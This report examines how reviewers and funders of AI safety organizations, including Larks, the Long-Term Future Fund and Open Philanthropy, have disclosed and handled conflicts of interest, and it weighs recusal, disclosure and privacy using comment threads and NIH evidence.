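# Disclosing conflicts of interest when reviewing and funding AI safety organizations

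## Why evaluators of AI safety work often know the people they assess

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Much of it takes place in small non-profits and university groups, or among individual researchers who live from grant to grant. Most of their donors lack the time or technical background to tell strong projects from weak ones, so they rely on evaluators who read the research, talk to the researchers, and then either advise donors or distribute pooled money themselves.

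Evaluators often know the people they assess. They may be friends or housemates, they may have worked together, or the evaluator may have given the organization money in the past. Such a tie or stake is a conflict of interest if it could sway the evaluator's judgment, or could reasonably appear to. Disclosure means telling other people about it, and recusal means withdrawing from the decision because of it.

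### What counts as a conflict

Under that definition, an evaluator can have a conflict and still judge fairly. In February 2020 Oliver Habryka, a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which pooled donations for projects on long-term risks, posted a draft conflict policy online for comment, titled *Request for Feedback*. One commenter suggested that managers report any connection that "a reasonable person could believe might have influenced a decision", and cited the Australian public service, where staff declare perceived conflicts as well as real ones. It seems right to base the test on how a connection looks to an outsider, because a donor can find out that a grantmaker lives with an applicant but can't observe the grantmaker's thinking.

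Calling something a conflict of interest does not mean accusing anyone of bias. Two other commenters on Habryka's draft disagreed about how much bias to expect. One could not imagine voting objectively on a housemate or close friend, and doubted that people in general could. The other answered that heads of companies regularly reassign or fire people they have lived and worked with, and that many do it sensibly. Both may be right about different people. Bias can also work against a friend, since an evaluator anxious to look impartial might hold a friend to a harsher standard than a stranger.

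Conflicts come in four main kinds. A financial conflict exists when the evaluator, or someone close to them, stands to gain or lose money, for example because the applicant pays their salary or employs their partner. A professional conflict exists when the evaluator used to be the applicant's colleague or intern, is running a project with them, is considering them for a job elsewhere, or belongs to an organization that competes with theirs for donations. Personal conflicts arise from friendship, a shared house, romance or family, and also from hostility, because an old quarrel can bias a judgment. Past donations can also create a conflict. An evaluator who once gave money to a charity may want to have been right about it, and an evaluator whose own project once took a large gift from the applicant may feel indebted.

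Ordinary conflict policies deal mainly with money and jobs. The LTFF's managers already had to follow the Centre for Effective Altruism's general policy on direct financial and professional relationships, and Habryka drafted a supplement to cover other conflicts. His reason was that more than half of the most concrete conflicts he had seen lead to abuses of power, in this community and others, came out of romantic relationships, and that the institutions' high-level policies had done basically nothing about them. This is one person's tally of cases he mostly could not discuss in public, so it is weak evidence of how often such conflicts occur, but it is a decent reason for conflict policies to cover personal relationships.

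Removing a financial conflict of interest can leave personal ones in place. When the LTFF closed in 2026, its managers decided to send much of the remaining money through Lightcone Commons, a funding platform that Habryka had just started. The platform normally charges a 3% fee for itself and 2% for its evaluators. Caleb Parikh, who led the LTFF, wrote in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that Lightcone had agreed to waive both fees to avoid any perception of a conflict. A commenter welcomed the waiver but thought personal ties were a bigger problem than fees, because in so small a field many recipients would be friends and former colleagues of the people giving the money. The commenter considered this inevitable, and acceptable as long as everyone recognized it.

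### Three evaluators and the people they answer to

Larks, a pseudonymous writer, reviewed AI safety charities every year from 2016 to 2021. The work was unpaid, done around a day job, and meant for donors who had already chosen AI risk as their cause. Larks read what each organization had published during the year, judged its worth, and compared that with the organization's budget. Larks likened the role to that of a securities analyst, or of GiveWell, which evaluates global health charities. Donors were free to ignore the advice, and in several of the reviews Larks put the final choice of where to donate into a simple letter-swapping cipher so that readers could make up their own minds first.

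Larks therefore answered only to readers. Readers who doubted the verdict on a paper could read it themselves, but they could learn that Larks was friends with its author only if Larks mentioned it.

The stakes were higher for the LTFF because it spent other people's money. It started in 2017 as part of EA Funds, a donation service within effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of time or money. Anyone could donate, and a small committee of fund managers read the applications and recommended grants. According to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, the LTFF made more than 820 grants over its life, worth just under $35 million. For some years, donors' main source of information was the payout report, a public account of each grant round that gave the reasons for each grant.

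Some donors relied on one set of evaluators to choose another. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, runs its own pooled fund for catastrophic risks. *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* explains that since 2023 Giving What We Can had allocated this money on the advice of two grantmakers it had assessed and trusted, one of them EA Funds through the LTFF.

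The LTFF closed in August 2026. Parikh explained that its name was retired because he thought the fund's track record mostly reflected the judgment of particular people, and that a new team should earn its own reputation. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* describes a full-time team running the replacement, the Transformative AI Fund. At launch, Lowe Lundin was head of fund, working with the director of EA Funds, and a second grantmaker had yet to be hired. Parikh stayed on as an adviser, and some of the old managers planned to keep making grants part-time through other bodies.

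Open Philanthropy was the largest early funder of AI safety work, and for most of its history it advised very few donors. It grew out of a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became an independent organization in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). On 18 November 2025 it changed its name to Coefficient Giving. A key reason was that it wanted to work with many more donors (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Good Ventures is still its largest funding partner, but Berger (2026) reports in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that it directed over $1 billion in 2025, more than $200 million of it from donors other than Good Ventures.

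Coefficient Giving's spending on AI safety has grown quickly. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports $168 million for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024, $351 million in 2025, and a pace of more than $1 billion for 2026. Staffing has not kept up. In spring 2026 the organization was trying to hire ten or more grantmakers and senior generalists for its catastrophic risk teams, and later that year it still named staff time as the main limit on its work.

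One commenter on Habryka's draft compared Open Philanthropy to a private company and the LTFF to a public one. The few owners of a private company can question its managers and have real influence over them, so they can do without published accounts. Shareholders in a public company depend on what it publishes, and the LTFF's donors were in much the same position. The comparison worked well in 2020 but fits Coefficient Giving a little less well now. One of its grantmakers writes in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that its staff also advise dozens of other AI safety funders, and it seems unlikely that all of these funders know the staff as well as Tuna and Moskovitz do.

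### Why the ties are so common

The size and recipients of LTFF grants are a large part of why evaluators often know the people they assess. By the fund's own figures, it received 211 applications in 2020 and funded 34 of them, for about $1.3 million. From March 2022 to March 2023, it received 878 and funded 263, for about $9.1 million. The average grant was under $40,000 in both periods, and a large share went to individuals. When an applicant is a single person with a plan for the next six months, judging the project largely means judging the person.

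In 2020 the fund had five managers, all volunteers with other jobs. A manager typically worked three to ten hours a week, and for years EA Funds had only one full-time employee across all its funds. Five people working ten hours a week would have had about three hours for each of those 878 applications. The fund had brought in extra and temporary managers by then, so the real figure may have been somewhat higher, but it still left little time to get to know a stranger. A manager could much more quickly assess an applicant whose work they had already followed for two years.

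Habryka wrote in 2020 that for most grants only one or two committee members had enough context to tell whether the grant was a good idea, and that these were usually the same people who had conflicts. He estimated that the whole committee could spend at most an hour together on any one grant. The problem got worse as the volume grew, and by 2023 a single manager looked at most applications, with the chair as a second reviewer.

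These conflicts arose partly because the LTFF deliberately chose evaluators who work in the field. Parikh says part of the fund's thesis is that grant decisions should rest with people who spend most of their working lives doing what the grantees do, such as running organizations, doing technical research or working on policy. He doubts that full-time grantmakers easily develop the deep understanding needed to back an overlooked idea. If he is right, the fund benefited from recruiting insiders, but its applicants then included their colleagues, collaborators and friends. Funders also had ties to each other. For example, the person who became chair of the LTFF in February 2021 worked at Open Philanthropy while holding the post.

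The figures show why a conflict was hard to work around when one came up. The obvious remedy is to pass the file to a colleague, but that works only if a colleague understands it. The figures don't show what share of applicants had a friend on the committee. Anybody could apply to the LTFF without an introduction, and from 2021 at any time of year, which must have brought in many people the committee didn't know.

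In the comments on Habryka's draft, one commenter argued that conflicts were rarer at Open Philanthropy, a larger funder, because most of its grants went to people outside the effective altruism community. Habryka thought the difference was small. He said that grantmakers make friends in whatever field they fund, so staff who work on pandemics will have friends in pandemic preparedness. The commenter may well have been right about Open Philanthropy's grants as a whole, but Habryka's view seems more accurate for its AI safety grants, which went to a small field with many of the same people in it.

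Coefficient Giving's current way of working probably adds to these ties. Its grantmakers now spend more time spotting gaps in the field, recruiting founders to fill them, and helping those founders get started. A grantmaker who does this has a professional stake in the organization before the first grant goes out, and a bigger one when the renewal comes up. A typical grant needs active sign-off from only one person besides the main investigator, which makes decisions faster but also makes them depend heavily on what that person knows about the investigator.

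Evaluators who belong to no institution also accumulate conflicts over time. Larks had very few in the early years of the reviews and a large number by 2021.

### What an evaluator can do about a tie

There are five usual responses, and an evaluator can combine them.

- Internal disclosure: the evaluator tells colleagues about the tie, and they can give the evaluator's opinion less weight.
- Public disclosure: the evaluator tells donors and readers, normally alongside the recommendation in question.
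- Second assessment: someone with a weaker tie, or none, forms a separate opinion of the applicant.
- Recusal: the evaluator withdraws from the decision, either while still supplying information (the weak form) or without taking any part at all (the strong form).
- Veto: colleagues block a grant that they think owes more to the tie than to the merits of the work.

Most of these five measures require colleagues. A committee like the LTFF's could in principle use all of them, but with one or two competent judges per project, a second assessment was hard to arrange and a recusal could leave nobody to decide. A lone reviewer like Larks can ask outsiders to read a draft, as Larks did every year, or leave an organization out of the review. Public disclosure is almost the only other option.

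## How reviewers and funders have declared their ties

Larks's reviews ended with a short statement of personal ties. The wording changed considerably between 2016 and 2021, and some versions gave donors much more useful information than others. Funders can attach a disclosure to a single grant, which a general reviewer can't easily do.

### Larks's statements from 2016 to 2021

Larks's first statement, in December 2016, was brief. Larks disclosed an internship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that does mathematical research on AI safety, a very brief period of volunteering at Giving What We Can, and a past job application to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). Larks also reported having personal friends at many of the organizations under review, but did not say which ones. That was not much help to donors, because the review was meant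 to compare the organizations with each other.

Larks named them a year later in the 2017 statement, which listed friends at MIRI, FHI, AI Impacts (a small group that studies when advanced AI might arrive), and two university centers, one in Cambridge and one in Berkeley. The only organization where Larks had no friends was the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a very small group that works on several kinds of catastrophe. Larks wrote that readers worried about bias should give GCRI more weight, but that having no friends there also meant having less direct knowledge of it. Larks had no financial ties except as a donor, and had never had a romantic relationship with anyone who had been at any of the organizations.

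The advice about GCRI is useful because readers can see in which direction the review is likely to be wrong. A donor choosing between GCRI and MIRI could lean a little further toward GCRI than Larks did. The advice doesn't help a donor choose between MIRI and the Berkeley center, since Larks had friends at both, and "personal friends" covers a wide range of closeness.

The 2018 review covered more organizations, so its disclosure list was longer. Larks reported having friends at ten of them and "not really" at eight others, and apologized to any forgotten friends in the second group. Larks repeated the advice to give more weight to the organizations where Larks had no friends.

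The 2020 statement no longer mentioned the friendships or the job application to FHI. It still listed the MIRI fellowship and the volunteering, and it now mentioned that Larks's wife had done some contract work for Open Philanthropy. Larks didn't explain the omissions. Friendships at ten organizations seem unlikely to have all ended in two years, so a donor who read only the 2020 review probably learned less about Larks's ties than one who had read the 2018 review. The note about Open Philanthropy also came at the end of a very long document, far from the pages that assessed the organization.

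The 2021 review discussed conflicts of interest before covering any organization, and told readers not to skip that discussion. Larks had always held demanding standards on the issue and had criticized others for being lax. But that year Larks had accumulated many conflicts, and another ethical constraint prevented disclosing them all individually. Readers should therefore assume that Larks could be "conflicted on any and all reviewed organisations".

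The list from 2018 shows that the very few conflicts Larks reported for earlier years can't have included friendships, so Larks was probably using the term more narrowly than this report does. If so, the new conflicts of 2021 were probably more serious than friendships. Readers had no way to find out, and there was no group like GCRI toward which they could adjust their views. They could only trust the whole review a little less. Larks seems to have accepted this, and wrote beside the final verdict that it should not count as a recommendation of any sort and was "just where I am donating this year".

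### Where Larks's own money went

Larks's donations offer a rough check on the statements, and GCRI did rather well from them even though Larks had no friends there. In 2016 Larks gave to MIRI and FHI, with a smaller gift to GCRI. In 2017 Larks made significant donations to both MIRI and GCRI and a much smaller one to AI Impacts.

The 2018 decision is the best evidence that friendship did not determine where Larks donated. MIRI had just announced that it would keep most of its research secret. Larks had been a fellow there, had friends there, and had given it money for many years, but wrote that it was impossible to donate in good faith to an organization that disclosed so little. Larks donated to the Berkeley center and GCRI instead. This was only one decision, about an unusually visible change of policy, so it doesn't rule out that Larks would judge a friend's mediocre paper more leniently.

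The gifts were also ties, though Larks's statements mentioned them only as an exception to having no financial ties. The clearest account of how long Larks had supported MIRI was in the 2018 verdict, which was written in cipher.

### Larks's other safeguards

Larks relied mainly on published papers, reasoning that inside information tends to favor the people one is close to, whereas anyone can check a public document. Larks admitted that this meant missing many relevant facts. Choosing which papers to cover still left plenty of room for judgment, and in 2020 Larks called the criteria "rather subjective".

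A reviewer's familiarity with an organization could also count against it. In the 2016 review, Larks considered reporting past cases of financial mismanagement but decided the information was not very useful to donors. Larks knew about such a case at one organization and not at another mainly because Larks knew the first one better, and it would be unfair to punish an organization for that.

Organizations could read a draft before publication. Six received a draft in 2016, and by 2021 at least 22 had received the section about themselves. This is a good way to catch factual errors, although it didn't always work smoothly. In the comments on the 2019 review, Oliver Habryka posted clarifications about the LTFF and at first thought Larks had left out some of the fund's corrections, but the fund hadn't sent them yet.

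Showing drafts to the organizations does little to reduce bias, and it gives them some influence over the text. After the 2018 review came out, Larks removed some language about one organization at its request and added a note about the removal. The note was a good idea, but later readers can't tell from it whether the removed language was wrong or the organization just didn't like it.

Larks thanked three outsiders by name for checking the draft of the 2016 review, but thanked only anonymous reviewers in the 2021 review. Anonymity may have made it easier for them to be frank, but it also meant that donors couldn't tell whether the reviewers had ties of their own.

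The final verdict was written in rot13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet. Hiding the verdict probably reduced the influence of any bias in the choice, but it couldn't do the same for bias in the assessments of individual papers and organizations, which were in plain English.

In 2021 Larks added a poll that asked each organization which other organization it would most like to see funded. The LTFF won by a wide margin. The poll served partly as a second assessment by people who knew the field, but most of them worked in the same small community, and some might have hoped for an LTFF grant. Larks thought their expected share of any extra money was too small to matter much, but warned that organizations with closer social ties to the reviewer were probably more willing to answer, so the poll did not entirely avoid conflicts of interest.

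Larks decided not to write a 2022 review and announced this in a short post, partly in case someone else wanted to take over. One of the reasons was "I have a lot of conflicts of interests now." The others were that the work took too much time, that large donors had made a small donor's choice matter less, and that Larks no longer needed the reviews to stay involved in the community. Larks didn't rank these reasons, so it would be wrong to say that conflicts ended the series. A commenter suggested hiring a research assistant, which would have saved time but not removed the conflicts. Giving an assistant sole charge of the most sensitive sections might also have revealed which ones they were.

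### Conflict notes in the LTFF's payout reports

The Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019) payout report covers 13 grants worth $415,697. Individual managers wrote up the grants under their own names, and sometimes separated their own opinions from the committee's. For example, one manager notes that a view in their write-up didn't come up when the committee discussed the grant, so the other managers may or may not agree. This lets donors see whose judgment a conflict of interest might have affected.

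Alex Zhu wrote up four of the grants, worth $83,000 in total. Three of them, worth $53,000, include a conflict-of-interest note. One grantee was living with Zhu and doing odd jobs, another was a friend and former housemate, and the third was a friend from university. These three grants made up about 13% of the round's funding.

The grant to the current housemate shows why such a note is needed. It paid $23,000 for a year of improving skills such as programming, theoretical neuroscience and game theory, with the aim of contributing to AI safety research. The evaluator of a plan like that is mostly judging the person, and without the note donors would not have known that the evaluator and the grantee shared a home.

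Habryka added a second assessment of this grant. It made sense to give this grant extra scrutiny, since a current housemate is a closer tie than a former one. Habryka served with Zhu on a small committee, so his opinion was less independent than an outsider's, but he could give donors his own reasons. Donors might well have disagreed with both managers. In the 2020 review, Larks was generally somewhat skeptical of paying people to "level up" their skills, which this grant did.

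Donors could at least have that argument, because they knew who the grantee was and what the money was for. But in 2020 the fund granted a PhD student roughly $40,000, about 3% of that year's total, without publishing the student's name.

Larks was fairly confident that the fund's grant to an anonymous student was a decent one. The fund had described the grant's purpose, reported no conflicts of interest, and brought in an additional outside reviewer. It had also said the student had a strong track record in technical AI safety, and Larks couldn't think of anyone fitting that description who would be a severe mistake to fund. Larks understood why someone might want privacy, but found it a bit concerning that anonymity made it harder for donors to oversee the fund.

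That mixed verdict seems right. When a grantee is named, many people outside the fund could notice an undisclosed tie, such as an old flatmate or a former colleague. When a grantee is anonymous, donors have to take the fund's word that there are no conflicts. The outside reviewer partly made up for this, and the practice did limited damage at 3% of the year's grants. It would be much harder to defend for a large share of the money.

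The fund became less open the following year. In the 2021 verdict, Larks called the fund's public disclosure weak but thought that what it had shared privately was adequate, and gave it that year's donation. Larks was probably being candid, but readers couldn't see the private evidence, so they had to trust a reviewer who had conflicts of interest and couldn't list them.

### Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI

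Open Philanthropy used a third form of disclosure, a statement of relationships on a grant's public page. In March 2017 it announced a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit research lab. As part of the arrangement, Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board.

Open Philanthropy's page on the grant disclosed that two OpenAI researchers were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to the sister of one of them. The disclosure is admirably plain, and readers need no knowledge of the field to see how close these ties were.

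But the statement did not mention a recusal or a second assessment. This omission mattered more than it would have for a junior grantmaker, because Karnofsky ran the organization and his staff might have found it hard to overrule him. The grant also created a new tie. Once Karnofsky was on OpenAI's board, he shared responsibility for its success, so any later decision about funding it would have involved a professional conflict as well as the personal ones.

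Larks had already objected to a similar case in the 2016 review, which called the disclosures section of Open Philanthropy's assessment of MIRI "painful to read". That assessment had led to a $500,000 grant. Larks thought that analysts should not normally live with the people they assess or date their coworkers. Open Philanthropy had at least disclosed the facts behind this complaint. A funder that discloses awkward ties will attract criticism that a more secretive one avoids, which may be part of why Open Philanthropy later disclosed less.

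### What makes a disclosure usable

To decide how much to discount an evaluator's opinion, a donor reading a disclosure needs to know what the tie is, how strong it is, when it existed, which decision it affects, and what anyone did about it. The examples above cover these points unevenly.

| Disclosure | Tie | Strength | Timing | Decision affected | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larks, 2017 | Past fellowship, job application, friends at five organizations | Vague for the friendships | Friendships current, the rest past | Any comparison with GCRI | Advice to give GCRI more weight |
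| Larks, 2020 | Past fellowship, wife's contract work, no friendships listed | Amount of contract work not given | Past, without dates | Left for readers to infer | No specific advice |
| Larks, 2021 | Not named | Not given | Mostly new that year | Possibly all | Verdict not to count as a recommendation |
| Grant to Zhu's housemate, 2019 | Shared home, odd jobs | Clear | Current | One $23,000 grant | Second assessment |
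| Anonymous grant, 2020 | None reported | Does not apply | Does not apply | One grant, recipient unnamed | Outside reviewer |
| OpenAI grant, 2017 | Shared house, engagement, advisory roles | Clear | Current | One $30 million grant | None stated |

The note on Zhu's housemate is the best of them, partly because it states a fact, and it is hardly longer than the others. A donor can roughly judge the strength of a tie from "lives with me" but has to guess from "friend", and evaluators who try to grade their own friendships will probably be lenient. Dates also help donors judge a tie, since a housemate who moved out last month is a different case from one who moved out ten years ago.

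A usable disclosure can be very short. In the comments on Larks's 2019 review, a researcher who defended MIRI's secrecy began by saying that MIRI funded their research and that the opinions were their own. Readers knew about the tie, its timing and the opinion it might affect before they reached the argument.

The detail evaluators most often leave out of their disclosures is how they handled the tie. The omission is understandable in Larks's case, but a donor who learns that a fund's grantmaker lives with an applicant will want to know whether that grantmaker cast the deciding vote.

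## Deciding what a conflicted evaluator may still do

The August 2019 payout report disclosed that one LTFF manager had lived with a grantee, but not whether he had voted on the grant. The fund had no detailed written policy for such cases at the time. When a reader asked how managers handled them, Habryka described an informal procedure.

### The LTFF's procedure in 2019

The managers kept all applications in a shared spreadsheet, where each could vote and suggest an amount. Handling a conflict of interest took up to four steps.

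1. The manager with the tie, or a colleague who suspected one, described it in a comment next to the application.
2. The other managers read the comment and decided whether that person should withdraw from voting.
3. Any manager could veto any grant, including one that seemed to rest on a colleague's friendship.
4. If the conflicted manager's vote had mattered to the final decision, the fund described the tie in the payout report and sometimes added a second assessment.

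According to Habryka, the other managers had so far always agreed with a conflicted manager's own view on whether to withdraw. This may be because managers judged their own ties well or because nobody liked to overrule a colleague.

The fourth step had a weakness. If a manager argues for a friend and persuades the rest of the committee, the manager's own vote no longer makes a difference. Under a strict reading of the rule, donors would not hear about that friendship, although it may have been why the application got serious consideration.

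### Habryka's draft thresholds

Habryka's February 2020 draft, *Request for Feedback*, would have put much of this in writing. Under the draft, few ties would block a grant or require a manager to step aside, on the premise that managers would often know the applicants. To compensate, the fund would liberally publish the ties of managers who stayed involved.

| Manager's tie to the applicant | Rule in the draft |
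|---|---|
| Romantic or sexual relationship, current or ended less than a year ago | Grounds for recusal |
| Close family | Grounds for recusal |
| Substantial past relationship that ended more than a year ago (roughly, more than three dates or two weeks) | Publish, unless the manager steps aside |
| Both currently involved with the same third person | Publish, unless the manager steps aside |
| Shared home | Publish, unless the manager steps aside |
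| Manager's partner or very close friend works for the applicant or depends on their money | Publish, unless the manager steps aside |
| Close friendship (about four hours a month together over the past year) | Disclose |
| Joint project with at least $10,000 at stake or more than 50 hours of work | Disclose |
| Manager is considering the applicant for an unrelated job or grant | Disclose |
| Ordinary friendship | No duty to disclose |

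The draft distinguished between telling colleagues and telling the public, but it didn't make clear which it meant for close friends and joint projects. It also had a longer list of softer factors, which left more to the managers' discretion. For example, a manager should lean toward disclosure if the applicant was in serious financial trouble, or if the manager and applicant had been through something intense together, such as a week-long silent retreat.

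Recusals would normally stay private, and the fund would publish nothing about applicants it turned down. A manager with a grudge could help get an application rejected without anyone outside the fund knowing about the grudge. Habryka acknowledged that this left many decisions without accountability. One commenter suggested sending rejected applicants a short explanation, including any conflicts, which they could share. That seems a good idea, though it would have taken time the managers didn't have.

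The three ties that Alex Zhu disclosed in August 2019 show how the thresholds would have worked. The first grantee had been living with Zhu and doing odd jobs for him, an arrangement that the Long-Term Future Fund reported had lasted about a month and a half. The draft would have let Zhu vote but required the fund to publish the shared home. (Habryka later considered an exception for houses with more than about seven people, having lived in one with at least 18 where he hardly knew many of the others.)

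The second grantee was a friend who had once been Zhu's housemate for a few months. The draft covered only current housemates, so it would have required disclosure only if the two still spent about four hours a month together. The same test would have applied to the third grantee, a friend from university. If neither friendship met it, the fund could have left out two of the three notes, covering $30,000 of the $53,000 in question. The draft encouraged managers to disclose more than it required, and Zhu might well have done so. But its minimum standard was probably weaker than the fund's existing practice.

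### Whether a conflicted manager should vote

Several commenters found the draft too lax. One thought it fairly obvious that a close friendship or an active collaboration should lead to recusal, and that any personal friendship should at least lead to disclosure. Another expected recusal to be easy on a committee, because one manager could stay in touch with the applicant while others made the decision. A company can similarly have someone else interview a candidate whom an employee recommended. This commenter also thought recusal would be less awkward for the manager's friends, who would worry less about a friend judging them.

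Habryka's main objection was that the conflicted manager was often the only one who understood the project. If that manager stepped aside, the others would either turn down a good grant or take the manager's word for it, in which case their votes would mostly reflect how much they trusted a colleague. He also thought that frequent recusals would punish applicants for working with grantmakers, and grantmakers for getting to know the projects they found most exciting. He preferred to count the conflicted manager's vote, perhaps at a reduced weight, and to put more effort into references and other outside checks.

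Habryka's example was the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group. He believed that Open Philanthropy staff had worked on the projects it grew out of, that some of them had moved to the center, and that the staff most involved also knew the most about whether to fund it. He doubted that they had recused themselves. The example shows why a funder might want such people to take part in a decision, but Habryka was guessing about how Open Philanthropy had made this one.

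Ben Pace, who had helped Habryka write up his 2019 grants, pointed to Open Philanthropy's essay on "hits-based giving". A funder that expects most of its impact to come from a few great successes may lose more by missing one than by backing several failures. This is a reason to tolerate some bias, but the hits-based approach also makes bias harder to detect, since a funder that expects most grants to fail can't learn much from the failure of a friend's project.

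Jonas Vollmer, who was running EA Funds by that autumn, saw little downside to recusal because the recused manager could still supply information and the others would have to look into the grant more carefully, which Habryka also wanted. Vollmer considered a veto less reliable because it works only if a colleague is paying attention. Habryka replied that a loosely connected committee would not learn what the recused manager knew. He thought people who could spend hundreds of hours talking to each other might, but he had never seen a group succeed.

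Larks objected to the kind of recusal under discussion. A US Supreme Court justice who recuses himself takes no part in the debate or the vote. Larks wrote that the policy would achieve nothing if a conflicted manager still made the decision in practice. He argued that the other managers should research the application and decide for themselves, which would also reduce the advantage of people already "in the community". An anonymous commenter doubted that anyone could vote objectively on a housemate or close friend, and suggested anonymous votes so that managers would be more comfortable turning down a colleague's friend.

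Larks and Habryka both described the danger of colleagues approving a grant because a friend of the applicant vouched for it, but they drew opposite conclusions. Larks's remedy needs managers with enough time and background to do the research, and the LTFF was short of both. But Habryka's argument applies only when nobody else can judge the project, so it is a good reason to allow exceptions but a much weaker reason to let managers vote on their housemates' applications in general.

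### Evidence from medical research grants

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, faces a similar problem. Committees of working scientists score its grant applications, and the members who understand a specialty best may also want it to get more money. In a 2013 working paper, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, the economist Danielle Li measured the effects of both expertise and bias by linking almost 100,000 applications to the committees that had reviewed them.

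Li counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. But good scientists attract more citations, so a simple comparison would have confused closeness with quality. The committees had permanent members, who serve four-year terms, and temporary members, who have similar qualifications but less influence. Li therefore compared applicants reviewed at the same meeting who had the same number of close reviewers but different numbers of permanent members among those reviewers.

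Li also needed to know how good the rejected applications were. Researchers often applied to the NIH with nearly finished work and published it even if they got no grant. Li could therefore match applications to papers that came out soon after the review and measure quality by citations to those papers.

Reviewers were biased toward applicants they were close to. Each additional permanent member who was close to an applicant raised the applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, about as much as a quarter-standard-deviation improvement in quality. But close reviewers were also better at telling good applications from bad ones. Li's measure of this, a correlation, was over 50% higher when at least one permanent member was close to the applicant. Ignoring these connections would have removed both the bias and the expertise, and lowered the quality of the funded research by 2 to 3%.

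In the published version of *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, Li (2017) concluded that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harms of bias. This supports Habryka's view that excluding insiders has a downside, although the downside at the NIH was small.

The comparison with the LTFF has serious limits. Citing someone's paper is a much weaker tie than sharing a home with them, and Li's figures don't measure how much friendship or romance would bias a reviewer. An NIH committee typically has 25 to 50 members, so one person's preference counts for less than it would among five fund managers. But the NIH can replace a specialist with another capable scientist, while the LTFF might have had nobody. Both the bias and the loss of expertise could therefore be larger at a small fund, and it isn't clear which would increase more.

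Li's calculation is also closer to the strong form of recusal, which removes the specialist's knowledge along with the bias. Vollmer wanted to keep the knowledge and remove only the vote, an arrangement Li didn't test. In the American Economic Association interview *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), Li called it a much harder problem to tell experts "we want all your information but we don't want your conflicts of interest."

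Reviewers don't always favor applicants whose work is close to their own. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (2016) cites an experiment with blinded reviews in which reviewers were harsher on such work. This may be because specialists see more of the flaws.

Li's estimate also leaves out people who never apply. Li told the American Economic Association that a student from a minority or a rural institution might decide not to enter a field that looks "clubby." Love's *When the Experts Are Biased* quotes Li as saying that researchers who expect bias may put less effort into their work and their applications. This may matter more in AI safety than in medicine, because the field is small and depends on newcomers.

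### Privacy and plain wording

Habryka preferred disclosure to recusal, but disclosure could expose applicants' private lives. Under the draft, a public grant report might describe a three-week relationship that an applicant had with a fund manager several years earlier. An anonymous commenter thought the fund should never publish such things. Applicants might stay away to protect their privacy, and those who needed the money might agree to a disclosure and regret it later.

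Habryka answered that the alternatives were no better, since automatic recusal would also put pressure on people and saying nothing seemed bad too. But recusals were private, so a manager could avoid publicity by stepping aside. One commenter proposed letting applicants request a recusal, either at the start or after seeing the planned disclosure. Habryka thought the natural time to object was when the fund showed applicants its final write-up. They could then ask the fund to change the text or to repeat the vote without certain managers.

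Letting applicants ask a grant manager to recuse themselves seems the best answer to the privacy objection, at least for past relationships. Donors have little use for the details of an old romance if the former partner had no say in the grant. The applicant would still face some risk, though, because the grant might fail without that manager's vote.

Other commenters worried about how the policy would look. One imagined a conservative donor reading the details and finding mentions of drug use, repeated references to sex, and the word "metamour" (a partner's other partner). Larks replied that disclosure exists to give donors information they consider relevant, and that if it persuades some of them not to donate, that is "a feature, not a bug". The first commenter answered that donors should be persuaded by the content, not the wording.

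Detailed thresholds can also reveal more than intended. If the fund publishes every friendship above four hours a month, readers can infer that a manager isn't close to anyone they don't list. The commenter who raised this suggested a short official policy with a more detailed explanation elsewhere. Habryka thought that was reasonable but still wanted the detail, because in his experience vague policies had failed to deal with romantic conflicts. Publishing both would have kept the detail available to managers and interested donors without putting it in front of everyone else.

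### Leaving the decision to a third party

Hamish Hobbs, another commenter, proposed that managers report even minor or merely apparent conflicts to a third party within the organization, which would choose the response. The third party could be a small board, another fund manager or someone at the Centre for Effective Altruism. It might require a recusal, a public disclosure or an extra opinion, or let the manager carry on as normal. Often a single exchange of emails would be enough. The fund would record the decision in case anyone complained later, but would not normally publish it. Hobbs said the Australian public service does much the same, with an agency head or senior manager deciding.

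Habryka had himself suggested a small external board for difficult cases. But he worried that its members would have even less time than the fund managers, and that organizations with many boards tend to spread responsibility until nobody really has any. A supporter of the idea replied that a board could be useful even if its members had very little time, because its job would be to prevent huge errors rather than to find the best decision in every case. The worry about spreading responsibility would also matter less if the third party were a single person, which Hobbs's proposal allowed.

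Open Philanthropy built a more elaborate system of this kind, but told the public less about individual ties. It generally stopped publishing relationship disclosures in August 2017, five months after announcing its grant to OpenAI. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* explains that its thinking about what was important to share had changed, and that some disclosures seemed to intrude unnecessarily on the privacy of staff and grantees. Open Philanthropy also took down most of its old disclosures, keeping a few that people had already discussed elsewhere or that readers needed to understand a grant.

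Staff still had to disclose their ties internally. According to Open Philanthropy's *Conflict of Interest Policy (Summary)* in 2025, everyone who investigated grants listed their relevant relationships and financial interests, including close friends, past employers and mentors, and updated the list at least once a year. The legal team reviewed the list, consulting the leadership, and decided which conflicts needed action. The investigator might have to tell the people approving the grant about the conflict, accept an independent reviewer, or withdraw, depending partly on whether another suitable reviewer was available. Staff could not get into trouble for disclosing too much, but failing to disclose a conflict could count against their performance.

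This was better than the LTFF's procedure in one important way, because people who weren't recommending the grant helped decide what its investigator could do. But outsiders couldn't check the lists or the decisions.

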